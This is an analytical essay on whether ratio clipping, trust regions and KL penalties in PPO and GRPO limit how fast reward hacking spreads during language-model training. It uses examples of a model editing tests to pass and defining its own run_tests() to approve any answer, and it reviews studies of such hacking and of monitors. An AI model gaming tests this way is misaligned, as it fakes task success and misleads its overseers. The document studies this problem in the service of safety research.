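# Ratio clipping and trust regions as limits on how fast constraint-breaking behavior grows in reinforcement learning

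## How reinforcement learning rewards a broken instruction, and what clipping does to an update

Ratio clipping is a rule for training models by reinforcement learning. For each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data, it compares the probability the model gives the token now with the probability it gave when the data was generated. Once the two differ by more than a set fraction, commonly 20%, training stops pushing that token further in the same direction. Engineers adopted the rule to keep training stable, but it also seems to limit how fast bad habits grow. If no token's probability can rise by more than 20% at a time, a model that discovers a way to cheat should need many updates before it cheats routinely. Whether this holds depends on details of the training loop.

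In reinforcement learning, a language model writes answers to prompts, a program or another model scores them, and an optimizer adjusts the model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Researchers call the model a policy, meaning a probability distribution over the next token given the text so far. A rollout is one complete answer sampled during training. An outcome reward is a score that depends only on how the rollout ends.

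In an example coding task, the prompt contains a function with a bug, a file of tests that the function fails, and the instruction "do not modify the tests". The reward is 1 if the tests pass at the end and 0 if they fail. The scoring program does not check whether the test file changed. In one rollout, the model changes the expected value in that file to match whatever the buggy function returns, and the tests pass. The rollout receives a reward of 1, the same as if the model had fixed the function.

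That rollout is a violation, meaning a response that breaks an explicit instruction the reward does not check. It is also reward hacking, the broader term for earning reward through a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the intended task.

### How the violation gets its push

The optimizer uses a rollout's advantage, which is how much better or worse it scored than some baseline, rather than its raw reward. In the simplest update, the optimizer multiplies the advantage by the gradient of each token's log-probability, which is the direction in weight space that makes the token more likely. A positive advantage therefore raises the probability of the rollout's tokens, and a negative one lowers it.

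The baseline can come from a second network that learns to predict reward. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), does without that network. It samples a group of rollouts for the same prompt and scores each against the others:

A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the policy produces eight rollouts for the coding task. Six fail, one repairs the function, and one breaks the instruction by editing the tests. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the repair and the test edit each get an advantage of +1.73. The six failures each get −0.58, even though several of them may have followed the instruction.

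If the bug is harder, so that no rollout repairs it and only the test-editor passes, the test-editor's advantage rises to +2.65. With a 0-or-1 reward, the advantage of a passing rollout is √((1−p)/p), where p is the share of the group that passed. DeepSeek sampled 64 rollouts per prompt, and a lone success among 64 would get +7.9. Training therefore reinforces a violation most strongly on the problems the model cannot yet solve honestly.

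Dividing by the standard deviation exaggerates this effect, and some later variants of GRPO omit it. Without the division, a passing rollout's advantage is 1−p, which still grows as successes get rarer.

Under the same formula, a violation that passes can never have a negative advantage, because no rollout scores above 1. If all eight rollouts pass, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update. This is true even if all eight edited the tests, so the reward then does nothing to move the policy away from editing them.

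GRPO computes one advantage per rollout and, as *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) puts it, broadcasts it uniformly to every token. In the violating rollout, the tokens that read the bug report and import libraries get the same positive advantage as the handful that open the test file and change a value. The ordinary tokens also appear in failing rollouts, where the negative advantage lowers their probability again, but the tokens that edit the tests appear mostly in rollouts that pass, so little offsets their gain.

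The original GRPO objective also gives less weight to each token in a longer answer, because it averages over the tokens within a rollout before it averages over rollouts. In *DAPO* (2025), an openly published training recipe, researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University objected that this weakens learning from good long answers. In the coding task, it would favor the shortcut. If the test edit takes 200 tokens and the honest repair takes 1,000, each token of the edit gets five times the weight.

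### The clipped objective, case by case

Trainers often want to change the weights several times using the same batch of rollouts. After the first change, the rollouts are slightly stale, because a different version of the model wrote them. The old policy is the version that generated the batch. To correct for the mismatch, the trainer weights each token by its probability ratio:

r = (probability under the current policy) / (probability under the old policy)

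The correction works while the two policies are close and gets unreliable as they separate. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, warned that maximizing r × A without any limit leads to excessively large updates. Their algorithm, PPO, maximizes this instead for each token, and GRPO took the formula over unchanged:

min( r × A, clip(r, 1−ε, 1+ε) × A )

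The clip function returns r while r lies between 1−ε and 1+ε, and returns the nearer edge otherwise. The clip bound ε is commonly 0.2, which gives a band from 0.8 to 1.2. What happens to a token depends on the sign of its advantage and on where its ratio sits:

| | r below 0.8 | r from 0.8 to 1.2 | r above 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive advantage | gradient pushes up | gradient pushes up | zero gradient |
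| Negative advantage | zero gradient | gradient pushes down | gradient pushes down |

For example, a token from the test-editing rollout in the coding task has A = 1.73. If its ratio has reached 1.3, the unclipped term is 1.3 × 1.73 = 2.25 and the clipped term is 1.2 × 1.73 = 2.08. The objective uses the smaller term, 2.08, which is constant while the ratio stays above 1.2, so its gradient is zero. If the ratio has instead fallen to 0.7, the unclipped term is 0.7 × 1.73 = 1.21 and the clipped term is 0.8 × 1.73 = 1.38. The unclipped term is now smaller, so the gradient raises the token's probability as usual.

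For a token from a failing rollout, with A = −0.58, the pattern is reversed. At a ratio of 1.3, the unclipped term, −0.75, is smaller than the clipped term, so the gradient lowers the token's probability. At 0.7, the clipped term is smaller, so the objective is flat and the gradient stops lowering that probability.

So clipping acts only on a token whose ratio has already left the band in the direction its advantage favors. Schulman and colleagues describe the clip as removing the incentive to move the ratio outside the band. In *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) write the same rule as a mask that multiplies each token's term by 0 in the two flat cases and by 1 everywhere else. Because the mask is never negative, clipping can remove a token's contribution to the update but cannot reverse it.

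This means the edge of the band is not a hard cap. Suppose the token that opens the test file starts at a probability of 0.10. One weight update raises it to 0.115, a ratio of 1.15, and its gradient is still nonzero. The next raises it to 0.126, a ratio of 1.26, which is past the edge of the band at 0.12. Its gradient is now zero, but the clip does nothing to return it to 0.12. The probability can even keep rising, because all tokens share the same weights, and an update that raises a similar token in another rollout may raise this one too. If the probability falls, the cause is a negative advantage in another rollout or some other part of the objective.

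### Batches, optimizer steps and the old policy

The word "step" often causes confusion here. A batch of rollouts is the set of answers that one fixed version of the policy generated. An optimizer step is a single change to the weights, and training may take one or more steps on the same batch. The clip measures how far the policy has moved from the version that generated the batch.

Shen and colleagues describe the PPO loop. The trainer saves a copy of the current policy as the old policy, samples rollouts from it, and records the probability of every token. It then computes the advantages and makes one or more passes over the batch, recomputing the ratios as the weights change. For the next batch it makes a fresh copy, which resets every ratio to 1 and re-centers the clipping band on the current policy. A token that ended the last batch at a probability of 0.12 now has an upper edge of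 0.144. Clipping is supposed to let a token's probability rise by a factor of at most 1+ε, but this growth cap applies to each batch, not to the whole run.

On the first optimizer step of a batch, the current policy and the old policy are the same, so every ratio equals 1 and there is nothing to clip. Schulman and colleagues note that the clipped and unclipped objectives agree to first order at that point. If the trainer takes only one optimizer step per batch, clipping has no effect even when it is enabled.

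*DeepSeekMath* reports a single policy update after each round of sampling. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives one to four gradient steps per batch as common practice. The *DAPO* recipe samples 16 rollouts for each of 512 prompts, 8,192 in all, and splits them into 16 portions with an optimizer step for each. The clip cannot affect a violation in the first portion on that pass, because the policy has not changed since sampling. By the last portion, the policy has been updated 15 times, and the clip may remove a violation's gradient if those updates happened to make the same tokens more likely.

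Large training systems often use one software system to generate rollouts and another to compute gradients. Qi and colleagues document that the two can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token even with identical weights. If the trainer takes the old probability from the generating software, ratios can start away from 1, especially for rare tokens. Clipping can then remove some gradient on the first step because of numerical noise rather than learning.

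### From a divergence constraint to a clip

The idea of limiting each update came from work on robots and video games. In *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015) studied how far a policy can safely move using data from the previous policy. That data can be used to estimate the new policy's expected reward, but the estimate gets less accurate as the new policy moves away from the old one. They measured this distance by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. They proved that the true expected reward is at least the estimate minus a constant C times the largest KL divergence in any situation the policy might face. If the advantages are exact, maximizing this lower bound at every update never lowers expected reward.

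The constant is impractically large because it contains the factor 4γ/(1−γ)², where γ is the discount on future rewards. With γ = 0.99, the factor is 39,600, and the penalty would allow only tiny steps. The 2015 algorithm, TRPO, therefore replaced the penalty with a constraint. It maximizes the estimate while keeping the average KL divergence between the old and new policies below a chosen limit. The policies within that limit make up the trust region.

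TRPO needs fairly heavy computation at each update, and it does not work with networks that use dropout or share weights between the policy and the reward-predicting network. PPO, its lightweight substitute, needs only ordinary gradients and a few changed lines of code. Its clip uses the ratio of the sampled token instead of the whole distribution, a substitution that Qi and colleagues criticize as unsuited to language models.

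To test clipping, Schulman and colleagues trained small networks on seven simulated robotics tasks, with three random seeds each, and scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Without any clip or penalty, the average was −0.39 because the score collapsed on one task. With clipping, the average was 0.82 at ε = 0.2, 0.76 at ε = 0.1, and 0.70 at ε = 0.3. The best version with a KL penalty instead of clipping averaged 0.74.

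These results are good evidence that limiting updates helps a policy collect reward, but they don't measure violations. TRPO's theoretical guarantee doesn't rule out violations either, because it applies to expected reward, which rises when the policy edits the tests. A policy that learns to edit the tests through small, well-estimated steps is still improving in the sense that TRPO guarantees.

### A region that moves and an anchor that stays

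Many training recipes include a second limit that also uses KL divergence and is easy to mistake for the trust region. This limit is a penalty on the distance between the current policy and a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning began. GRPO subtracts β × KL(current policy, reference model) from its objective, and DeepSeek set β to 0.04. PPO for language models usually subtracts the same penalty from the reward.

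Clipping and the penalty towards the reference model affect the coding task differently. Suppose test-editing becomes a little more common in each of fifty successive batches. The old policy is updated before each batch, so the trust region measures only the latest small change, and fifty permitted changes can add up to a policy that edits the tests nearly every time. The reference model stays fixed, so the penalty towards it covers the total change. Unlike clipping, the penalty also has its own gradient, which pulls the policy back. But this pull doesn't depend on what the behavior is, so it resists a new and better debugging technique as much as test-editing if both are equally far from the reference.

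*DeepSeekMath* includes an iterative version of GRPO in which the trainer periodically replaces the frozen reference with the current policy. The new reference includes any violation the policy has learned by then, and the KL penalty keeps the policy close to that reference in later training.

A penalty towards the old policy resembles the clip much more closely than a penalty towards the reference model does. Colletti and Holzinger (2026), in *KLip-PPO*, show that a KL penalty between successive policies reproduces the clip's gradient exactly if its strength varies from sample to sample as a step function that jumps at the boundary of the trust region. The two versions gave indistinguishable training curves on five simulated control tasks. The reference-model penalty has no such equivalence to the clip, because it measures change from the reference model rather than from the old policy.

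The distinction matters more now that many trainers have dropped the reference model. The *DAPO* recipe omits the penalty for moving away from that model, on the grounds that a model learning long chains of reasoning has to move far from where it began. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, many adaptations for reasoning tasks turn such penalties off entirely. In those runs, clipping is the only one of the two limits that remains.

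The clip has also loosened. *DAPO* introduced clip-higher, a clipping rule whose upper bound is looser than its lower one. It sets the bounds at 0.2 below 1 and 0.28 above it, so a token with a positive advantage keeps its gradient until its ratio passes 1.28.

### Where people part

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that changes only the clip bound in a task with a loophole. The arguments on each side therefore rely on derivations and on training runs set up for other purposes.

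Papers disagree about whether clipping actually removes gradient from the tokens that matter. *Rate or Fate?* (2026), a mathematical treatment of training with noisy rewards, leaves clipping out of its main equations because, with small enough steps, the ratio stays near 1 and the clip stays inactive. *Mirror Learning* (2022) argues instead that PPO fails to constrain the size of an update, whether measured by KL divergence or by probability ratios, so the policy moves outside the clipping band. On either account, clipping would limit growth less than the term "growth cap" suggests.

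People also differ on whether loosening the bound matters. *An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation* (2026), which trains its models with the DAPO objective, lists the looser upper bound as a benefit because training can use a large update to reinforce a rare success, such as a bug fix that passes all tests. Training would reinforce editing the test file in the same way if the reward depended only on whether the tests pass. Still, the increase from 1.2 to 1.28 is modest, and it doesn't affect a token whose probability ratio never reaches 1.2.

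Suppose clipping stretches the spread of test-editing from ten batches to thirty. The reward still favors the violation as much in the thirtieth batch as in the first. The delay helps only if a person or a monitor is reading rollouts and can stop the run, or if the model learns to repair the function honestly before test-editing takes over. Otherwise, training reaches the same policy twenty batches later.

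## The case that clipping slows a newly found violation

Clipping limits the increase in a token's probability to a percentage of its current value, so a rare token can gain very little in absolute terms from any one batch. A violation is rarest just after the policy finds it, so clipping should slow its growth most at that point.

### The growth cap

Let p be a token's probability under the old policy. The clip stops pushing the token up once its probability passes p(1+ε). Since no probability can exceed 1, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *UP*, write the highest value the token can reach in one batch as min(1, (1+ε)p). The next batch starts from that value at most and can multiply it by 1+ε again. After k batches:

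probability ≤ min(1, p(1+ε)^k)

Within a single batch, a token with probability p can gain at most εp. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) derives the same limit and notes that rare tokens reach it much earlier than common ones. With ε = 0.2, a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. *DAPO* points out that the formula gives 1.08 for a token at 0.9, so the clip does not limit that token or any other above 0.833.

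Clipping stops a token at the same probability ratio however large its advantage is. This would reduce the effect of the extra weight that GRPO gives to violations on problems the model cannot solve honestly.

*Steering RL Training*, an open-source experiment with the small language model Qwen3-4B, provides a realistic starting rate. The model solved programming problems, and a function named run_tests() checked its answers. A loophole let the model define its own run_tests(), which could approve any answer. Using the loophole is reward hacking but not strictly a violation, because no instruction forbade it. Before training, the model exploited or tried to exploit the loophole in 0.09% of its responses.

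Suppose a violation starts in 0.09% of responses and depends on a single token, and define onset as the point where it reaches half of all responses. Its rate must then grow by a factor of 50/0.09, or about 556. At ε = 0.2, this takes at least ln(556)/ln(1.2) = 6.32/0.182 = 34.7 batches, which rounds up to 35.

| Batches completed | Highest possible rate | Largest gain in the next batch |
|---|---|---|
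| 0 | 0.09% | 0.018 points |
| 10 | 0.56% | 0.11 points |
| 20 | 3.5% | 0.69 points |
| 26 | 10.3% | 2.1 points |
| 30 | 21.4% | 4.3 points |
| 35 | 53.2% | 10.6 points |
| 38 | 91.9% | 8.1 points |
| 39 | 100% | none |

Most of the delay comes while the violation is still rare. Its rate stays below 1% for the first 13 batches and below 10% for the first 25. After onset, the cap limits growth only weakly, and the rate rises from 53% to 100% in four more batches.

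These figures assume that the violation grows by the full 20% every time, which is unlikely at first. *Steering RL Training* used 256 responses per batch. At a rate of 0.09%, about four batches in five would contain no attempt, and training doesn't directly reinforce a behavior that isn't sampled. Clipping doesn't cause that part of the delay. It matters once an attempt is sampled and passes, because without it one success can greatly increase a rare token's probability.

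The reason lies in how a model converts the raw scores of candidate tokens, called logits, into probabilities. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows that the size of the unclipped gradient on those scores is proportional to 1−p, where p is the token's probability, so for a given advantage a rare token gets nearly the largest gradient possible. A rare token also needs the smallest increase in its score to reach a given ratio. If the other scores stay fixed, a token at 0.09% reaches a ratio of 1.2 when its score rises by 0.18, while a token at 50% needs a rise of 0.41 and one at 80% needs 1.79.

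*DAPO* reports that the tokens clipped at the upper bound had a mean probability below 0.2, which is some evidence that the clip reaches uncommon tokens. Those runs trained on mathematics, so they don't show that clipping ever slowed a violation.

### From one token to a whole response

The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. If a violation depends on one branching token, and the probabilities of the other tokens don't change, the probability of the whole response grows by a factor of at most 1.2 per batch.

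A violation that needs five unlikely tokens can grow much faster than one that needs a single unlikely token. Each of the five can become 20% more likely per batch, so the probability of the whole response can grow by a factor of 1.2^5, or about 2.5. If the five tokens start at roughly 25% each, the response starts at about 0.09% and could reach half of all responses in 7 batches, compared with 35 for a single-token violation that starts at the same probability. The cap is therefore strictest on simple violations, which seems backwards for a safety measure. Tokens that are already near-certain have no room to rise and don't add to the growth, so a test edit of 200 tokens may contain only two or three that add to it.

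A violation can take many forms, and its overall rate is an average over many prompts. If the probability of each form on each prompt can grow by at most 20%, the overall rate can also grow by at most 20%.

The run_tests() loophole looks close to the one-token case. The prompt mentions the function by name, and the model answered without a reasoning stage. After writing its solution, the model could either finish or begin another definition, and if it began one, it could copy the name from the prompt. Many versions of the function then worked. Trained models returned immediately, printed the test values without checking them, or hard-coded a few answers. The 0.09% figure also includes failed attempts, so it is roughly the rate at which the model began a definition. This is an inference from the setup, because a rate over whole responses doesn't show which token was unlikely.

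Editing a test file, as in the coding task described earlier, probably involves two branching points. Opening the file is ordinary debugging, but the model then has to start an edit and change an expected value. This would allow growth by a factor of 1.44 per batch and reduce the minimum to 18 batches. A model that reasons at length before acting may pass through more branching points, so the 35-batch figure applies less well to it.

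Measurements of trained models partly support this picture. *Sparse but Critical* (Alibaba, 2026) compared a base model's next-token distributions on competition mathematics with those of versions trained by reinforcement learning. The distributions were nearly identical at more than 83% of positions after DAPO training, and at more than 98% after training with SimpleRL, a stricter recipe. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* found that replacing about 10% of the base model's tokens with the trained model's choices was enough to match the trained model's accuracy.

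So training does seem to work through a minority of decisions. But 10% of a 1,000-token answer is still 100 tokens, and solving a competition problem is harder to learn than defining a function that approves everything. The two papers make it plausible that a violation depends on a few tokens, but they don't show that any particular violation depends on just one.

### What the cap needs in order to hold

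Clipping can slow a new violation only if the trainer takes several optimizer steps on each batch, as *DAPO* does. On the first step the probability ratio is still 1, so the clip has no effect, and that step alone could raise a token's probability by 20% or by 200%.

The ratio also has to stay near the bound once it gets there, although the clip does not pull it back. *The Clipping Function in PPO* (Liu, 2026) lists several things that keep ratios moderate anyway: training starts each batch at a ratio of 1, all tokens share one network, many recipes add a KL penalty, and the same token often gets a positive advantage in one rollout and a negative one in another.

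Tokens whose advantage takes both signs matter most here. Liu proves that if such a token's advantage is positive on average, the clipped objective is highest at a ratio of exactly 1+ε. Above that ratio, samples with positive advantage no longer push the ratio up, but those with negative advantage still push it down. The proof treats each token separately and doesn't require the probabilities to sum to 1. When Liu adds that requirement, the best ratio can lie outside the clipping band.

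A new violation may well meet Liu's condition, because early attempts can fail. The model might define run_tests() with real checks and then fail them. The violation's branching token then appears in both rewarded and unrewarded rollouts, and the failures pull the ratio back towards 1.2. This pull fades as the policy settles on versions that always pass. If that is right, the cap limits growth most while the violation is new and has the most room to grow. Whether training runs meet these conditions in practice is contested.

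### Good solutions grow slowly too

One objection is that the cap applies equally to good and bad behavior, because it depends only on p and ε. If an honest repair appears in 0.09% of the model's responses and also depends on one token, it needs the same 35 batches to appear in half of them.

Machine-learning researchers mostly know the cap as an obstacle to useful learning. *BandPO* (2026) objects that the permitted rise in a token's probability shrinks to zero as that probability approaches zero, which blocks new and effective strategies. Fan and colleagues remove the upper clip for rollouts with a positive advantage. Added to GRPO, their method had the highest average accuracy of twelve methods on five mathematics benchmarks. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* kept the least likely tokens out of the sampled rollouts. Even a mild filter substantially reduced what the model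 learned, so legitimate progress evidently depends on rare tokens too.

This evidence partly supports the case for a delay, since removing a limit that never acted would hardly improve anything. But it also means that a trainer who tightens the clip to slow violations should expect worse legitimate performance. If the legitimate solution and the violation start out equally rare, clipping slows both without changing which one becomes more common.

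The clip could still favor honest solutions where these are common from the start. Suppose the model repairs the function honestly in 20% of its responses and edits the tests in 0.09%. If both grow at the full 20% per batch, honest repairs make up nearly all responses after 9 batches, when the violation is still below 0.5%. A passing response gets an advantage of +2.0 when 20% of its group passes, but only +0.23 when 95% does. Training therefore reinforces the violation much less while it is still rare.

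Learning to debug takes a model more than nine batches, so the real competition between honest repairs and the violation is slower and its outcome less certain. The same test edit can also work on every problem, whereas honest repairs differ from one problem to the next. Even without clipping, a common solution has an advantage because it appears in more rollouts. Clipping adds protection against chance, since without it a single batch in which the violation happened to appear several times could erase much of the honest solution's lead.

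*Trust Region-Guided Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2019) analyzes how actions compete for probability in a simplified version of PPO. The policy samples one action per update, and if that action is rewarded, its probability rises by 20% of its current value. An action with probability p is sampled with probability p and then gains 0.2p, so its own successes add 0.2p² per update on average. An action that is three times as common therefore gains nine times as much, and it gains at the others' expense because probabilities sum to 1.

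Wang and colleagues give an example with three actions. The best has a reward of 1 and a starting probability of 20%, the second-best has a reward of 0.5 and starts at 60%, and the third has a reward of −50 and starts at 20%. The best action's expected probability falls to 17.6% after one update and to about 0.1% after six. They present this as a defect because the policy gets stuck on the second-best action. But if the common action is the honest repair and the rare one is the test edit, a safety-minded trainer would want this result. The example exaggerates the effect, however, because a batch with thousands of rollouts can contain both actions, and then the probabilities of both can grow by the same percentage.

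Language models also tend to shift towards behaviors that are already common, although researchers disagree about how much clipping contributes. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math models with rewards that carried little or no information about correctness, some of them random. The share of responses that used program code for reasoning rose from 65% to over 90%. Shao and colleagues attribute this rise to clipping, which they argue amplifies behaviors that were frequent before training. The Qwen models also became more accurate, but models from other families often did not.

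Chen and colleagues dispute part of that account. They calculate that the clip's bias is too weak to teach a model anything useful under random rewards, but they agree that clipping makes the policy more deterministic. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, likewise find that the upper bound lowers policy entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over alternatives. This happens because pretrained models already put most of their probability on a few tokens. Clipping therefore works against a violation such as test-editing while it is rare, but favors it once it becomes the usual response.

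The best measurement of competition from honest solutions is in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026). They trained Qwen3-4B with the run_tests() loophole on problem sets of different difficulty, ten runs each. They counted a run as reward hacking once exploits outnumbered correct answers, or if correct answers collapsed. On the standard set, where the model initially solved 20% of problems, every run without a monitor ended up hacking. On an easier set, where it initially solved 49%, hacking emerged in 60% of runs and about 70 steps later on average.

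When honest solutions are common, they can therefore hold a violation back, sometimes for an entire run. But Wong and colleagues trained on-policy, with each update using fresh rollouts from the current policy, so clipping had essentially no effect. The result supports the race described above between honest solutions and violations, but it doesn't show how much clipping would add to the honest solutions' lead.

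Hard tasks can shrink the lead that honest solutions have over violations. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models on puzzles such as Wordle and the Tower of Hanoi at five levels of difficulty, with a way to cheat always available. For most models and puzzles, cheating became more common as the puzzles got harder. The tests used finished models rather than training runs, with only ten games per setting. If the pattern also holds at the start of training, a violation on a hard problem starts at a higher rate and needs fewer batches to become dominant, and there are few honest solutions for the clip to favor.

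## The case that clipping seldom limits the growth

The delay calculated above assumes that the clip is binding, meaning that it removes gradient from the tokens a violation depends on. Often it isn't, because many recipes enable clipping but train in a way that never triggers it. Even when the clip does cut off a token's gradient, the token's probability can keep rising.

### One optimizer step per batch

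Clipping has no effect when the trainer takes only one optimizer step per batch. In *DeepTool*, He, Ding and colleagues (2026) train a model this way to solve math problems by running code. They show that the clip drops out of the objective, so each token's gradient is its advantage times the gradient of its log-probability. They also set the KL penalty to zero, so neither the clip nor the reference model restrains the policy.

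In principle, a single step can then be very large. Suppose the token that begins a violation has a probability of 0.09%. If one step raises its logit by 3 and leaves the other logits alone, its probability becomes 1.8%, almost 20 times as high. The updated policy then becomes the old policy for the next batch, so further growth is measured from 1.8%. If the probability grew by 20% per batch instead, the same rise would take 17 batches.

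Steps this large are unlikely because the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step, is tiny (one millionth in *DeepTool*). Most training code also limits the overall size of the gradient. These settings may well keep a violation's growth below 20% per batch. If so, they are limiting the growth, and changing ε would make no difference.

A policy can move far from where it started even when each step is small. In *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. Training was stable with two optimizer steps per batch, but with one step the reward rose at first and later collapsed, and the policy drifted far from the reference model. A small KL penalty did not prevent this.

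The collapse was a loss of reward rather than the spread of a violation, but it shows how far a policy can move while the clip is inactive. Such a collapse isn't inevitable. *DeepTool*'s reinforcement learning stage used one update per batch and raised accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark from 70.4% to 84.7%.

### Growth past the bound

When the trainer takes several steps per batch, the clip can take effect, but it acts only on new gradients. Adam, the optimizer that most language-model trainers use, moves the model's parameters along a running average of recent gradients. At its usual setting, a gradient contributes 10% of its weight on the step that computes it, 9% on the next step and 8.1% on the one after, so about 90% of its effect comes later. If the token's ratio passes 1.2 in the meantime, the clip blocks further gradients but leaves the earlier ones in the average. Trainers normally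 keep this average from one batch to the next, so some of the earlier gradients' effect continues after the old policy has changed.

How often the trainer uses each rollout also matters. *DAPO* makes only one pass over each batch, so if a single rollout contains the violation, its whole gradient usually goes through and the trainer doesn't use that rollout again. Clipping is much more likely to limit the update from a lone violation if the trainer makes several passes over the same batch.

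Even with several passes over each batch, ratios can move outside the clipping range. *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO* (Sun, Kurin and colleagues, 2022) measured this on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. With ε = 0.1, the value that performed best, the ratios should have stayed between 0.9 and 1.1. The largest reached about 4.48 and the smallest about 0.007, even though the learning rate fell steadily to zero during training. With more passes, the ratios grew without bound.

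If a violation could grow by a factor of 4.48 per batch, it would go from 0.09% of responses to half of them in 5 batches instead of 35. That is probably too pessimistic for language models, because 4.48 is the largest ratio observed, not a typical one, and because the robot chooses from a continuous range of movements, where a small shift in the policy can greatly change the probability density of a particular movement. Still, Colletti and Holzinger cite other work on control tasks in which auxiliary optimizations, rather than the clip, kept the policy within the trust region.

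### Rare successes get a large advantage

Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* that the clip bounds the ratio but not the advantage. While the ratio is near 1, the full advantage multiplies the gradient. In a group of 16 rollouts, a single success has an advantage of √15, or about 3.87. If half the group succeeds, each success has an advantage of 1. A violation that is the only passing response in its group therefore gets almost four times as much weight in the gradient as a success in an evenly split group.

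Clipping can offset this only once the ratio reaches the bound, which rarely happens on the first step or in a single pass.

The paper studies lucky guesses, which, like violations, an outcome reward cannot distinguish from honest solutions. Its remedy is to make the size of a correct answer's advantage independent of how many rollouts in the group succeeded. A 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on math with this method averaged 43.1% accuracy on four benchmarks with small sets of possible answers, compared with 38.5% under ordinary GRPO. On four benchmarks with open-ended answers, the two methods were nearly equal, at about 30%.

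Both cases used the same clipped objective, so clipping evidently didn't cancel the effect of the larger advantages. This is indirect evidence about violations, because the comparison measured accuracy rather than the growth of guessing.

### Waiting for a violation to appear

Early growth also depends on how often the model samples a violation. At the starting rate and batch size in *Steering RL Training*, only about 21% of steps contain an attempt and 2.3% contain two or more, so training mostly has to reinforce the behavior from a single rollout per step.

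Some models may never learn to exploit their reward. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable reward programs, notes that a policy too weak to produce an exploit cannot learn to use it. It also cites experiments in which Llama-3.1-8B resisted reward hacking even after researchers primed it to hack, unlike Qwen models of similar size.

A simple model compares this waiting with the delay from clipping. Suppose a violation's rate grows by a fixed factor in every batch that contains at least one example and stays the same otherwise. The table gives the expected number of batches for the rate to rise from 0.09% to 50% of responses, with 256 rollouts per batch.

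| Growth in a batch with a violation | Batches with growth | Batches spent waiting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 130 | 62 | 192 |
| 20% | 35 | 18 | 53 |
| 200% | 6 | 5 | 11 |

A 20% cap on growth per batch has no effect if the learning rate and the advantages produce growth of only 5%. If they would otherwise triple the rate of constraint-breaking behavior with each batch, a cap that held would extend the spread from 11 batches to 53. So sampling explains much of the early delay, but clipping can still matter in some cases.

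The wait for a violation to be sampled also depends heavily on batch size. In a batch of 8,192 rollouts, as in *DAPO*, a violation with a rate of 0.09% appears about seven times on average, and the chance that it doesn't appear at all is below one in a thousand. With batches that large, the sampling bottleneck largely disappears.

### How often the clip acts

Chen and colleagues measured how often clipping occurs when rewards are random. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on math problems but assigned each reward as if by a coin flip. Since these rewards contain no information about which answers are right, any consistent effect must come from something else, such as the clip. They did several runs with clipping at ε = 0.2 and several without it. The runs used groups of 16 rollouts, a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ and no KL penalty.

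The clip was active for about 0.1% of tokens on average and never for more than 0.2%. Chen and colleagues say the figure is usually below 1% for GRPO training in general.

They then estimated whether so little clipping could steer the policy. They treated the sum of ratio × advantage over all tokens in a response as the raw learning signal, and compared it with the change that upper clipping makes to that sum. With their settings and responses of 4,096 tokens, they calculated that the raw signal is at least about 17 times as large as that change. This is a theoretical lower bound based on the observed activation rate, not a direct measurement. They took 3.75 as the largest possible advantage in a group of 16, but their own theorem calls for √15, which lowers the bound slightly to 16.6.

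These results contradict those of Shao and colleagues, who attribute the benefits of random rewards to clipping. In their experiments, random rewards raised the same model's accuracy on MATH500 by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, a newsletter post by their co-author Nathan Lambert, links the effect to taking several gradient steps per batch. On this account, random rewards help Qwen2.5-Math because clipping amplifies its habit of reasoning in program code, which happens to improve its answers.

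Lambert's group tested this by training without clipping, in some runs by removing the clip from the objective and in others by choosing batch sizes so that each batch got only one optimizer step. Code reasoning no longer increased consistently, and accuracy showed no reliable gain. But in Chen and colleagues' runs, accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. Part of the disagreement may be chance, since unclipped training on random rewards is unstable and accuracy can rise in one run and fall in the next. Shao and colleagues kept the clipping explanation when they revised their paper in February 2026.

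A third explanation is contamination. If a model has already seen the test problems, almost any training might bring out the remembered answers. *Checking the Checkers* cites a study in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each problem, could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of MATH500, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Chen and colleagues prefer an explanation based on model strength, in which a model that is usually right produces fewer wrong answers for a random reward to reinforce. The review concludes that the question is still open because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings.

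Newer experiments suggest that the clipping and model-strength accounts are both incomplete. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of the open model OLMo-2 7B, one from the end of pretraining and one from slightly later. They trained both on the same stored rollouts with the same random rewards, running each combination of model and rollout source 16 times. On rollouts from the earlier version, the earlier model gained 0.6 percentage points on average and the later one 4.5. On rollouts from the later version, they gained 2.9 and 13.7 points, respectively.

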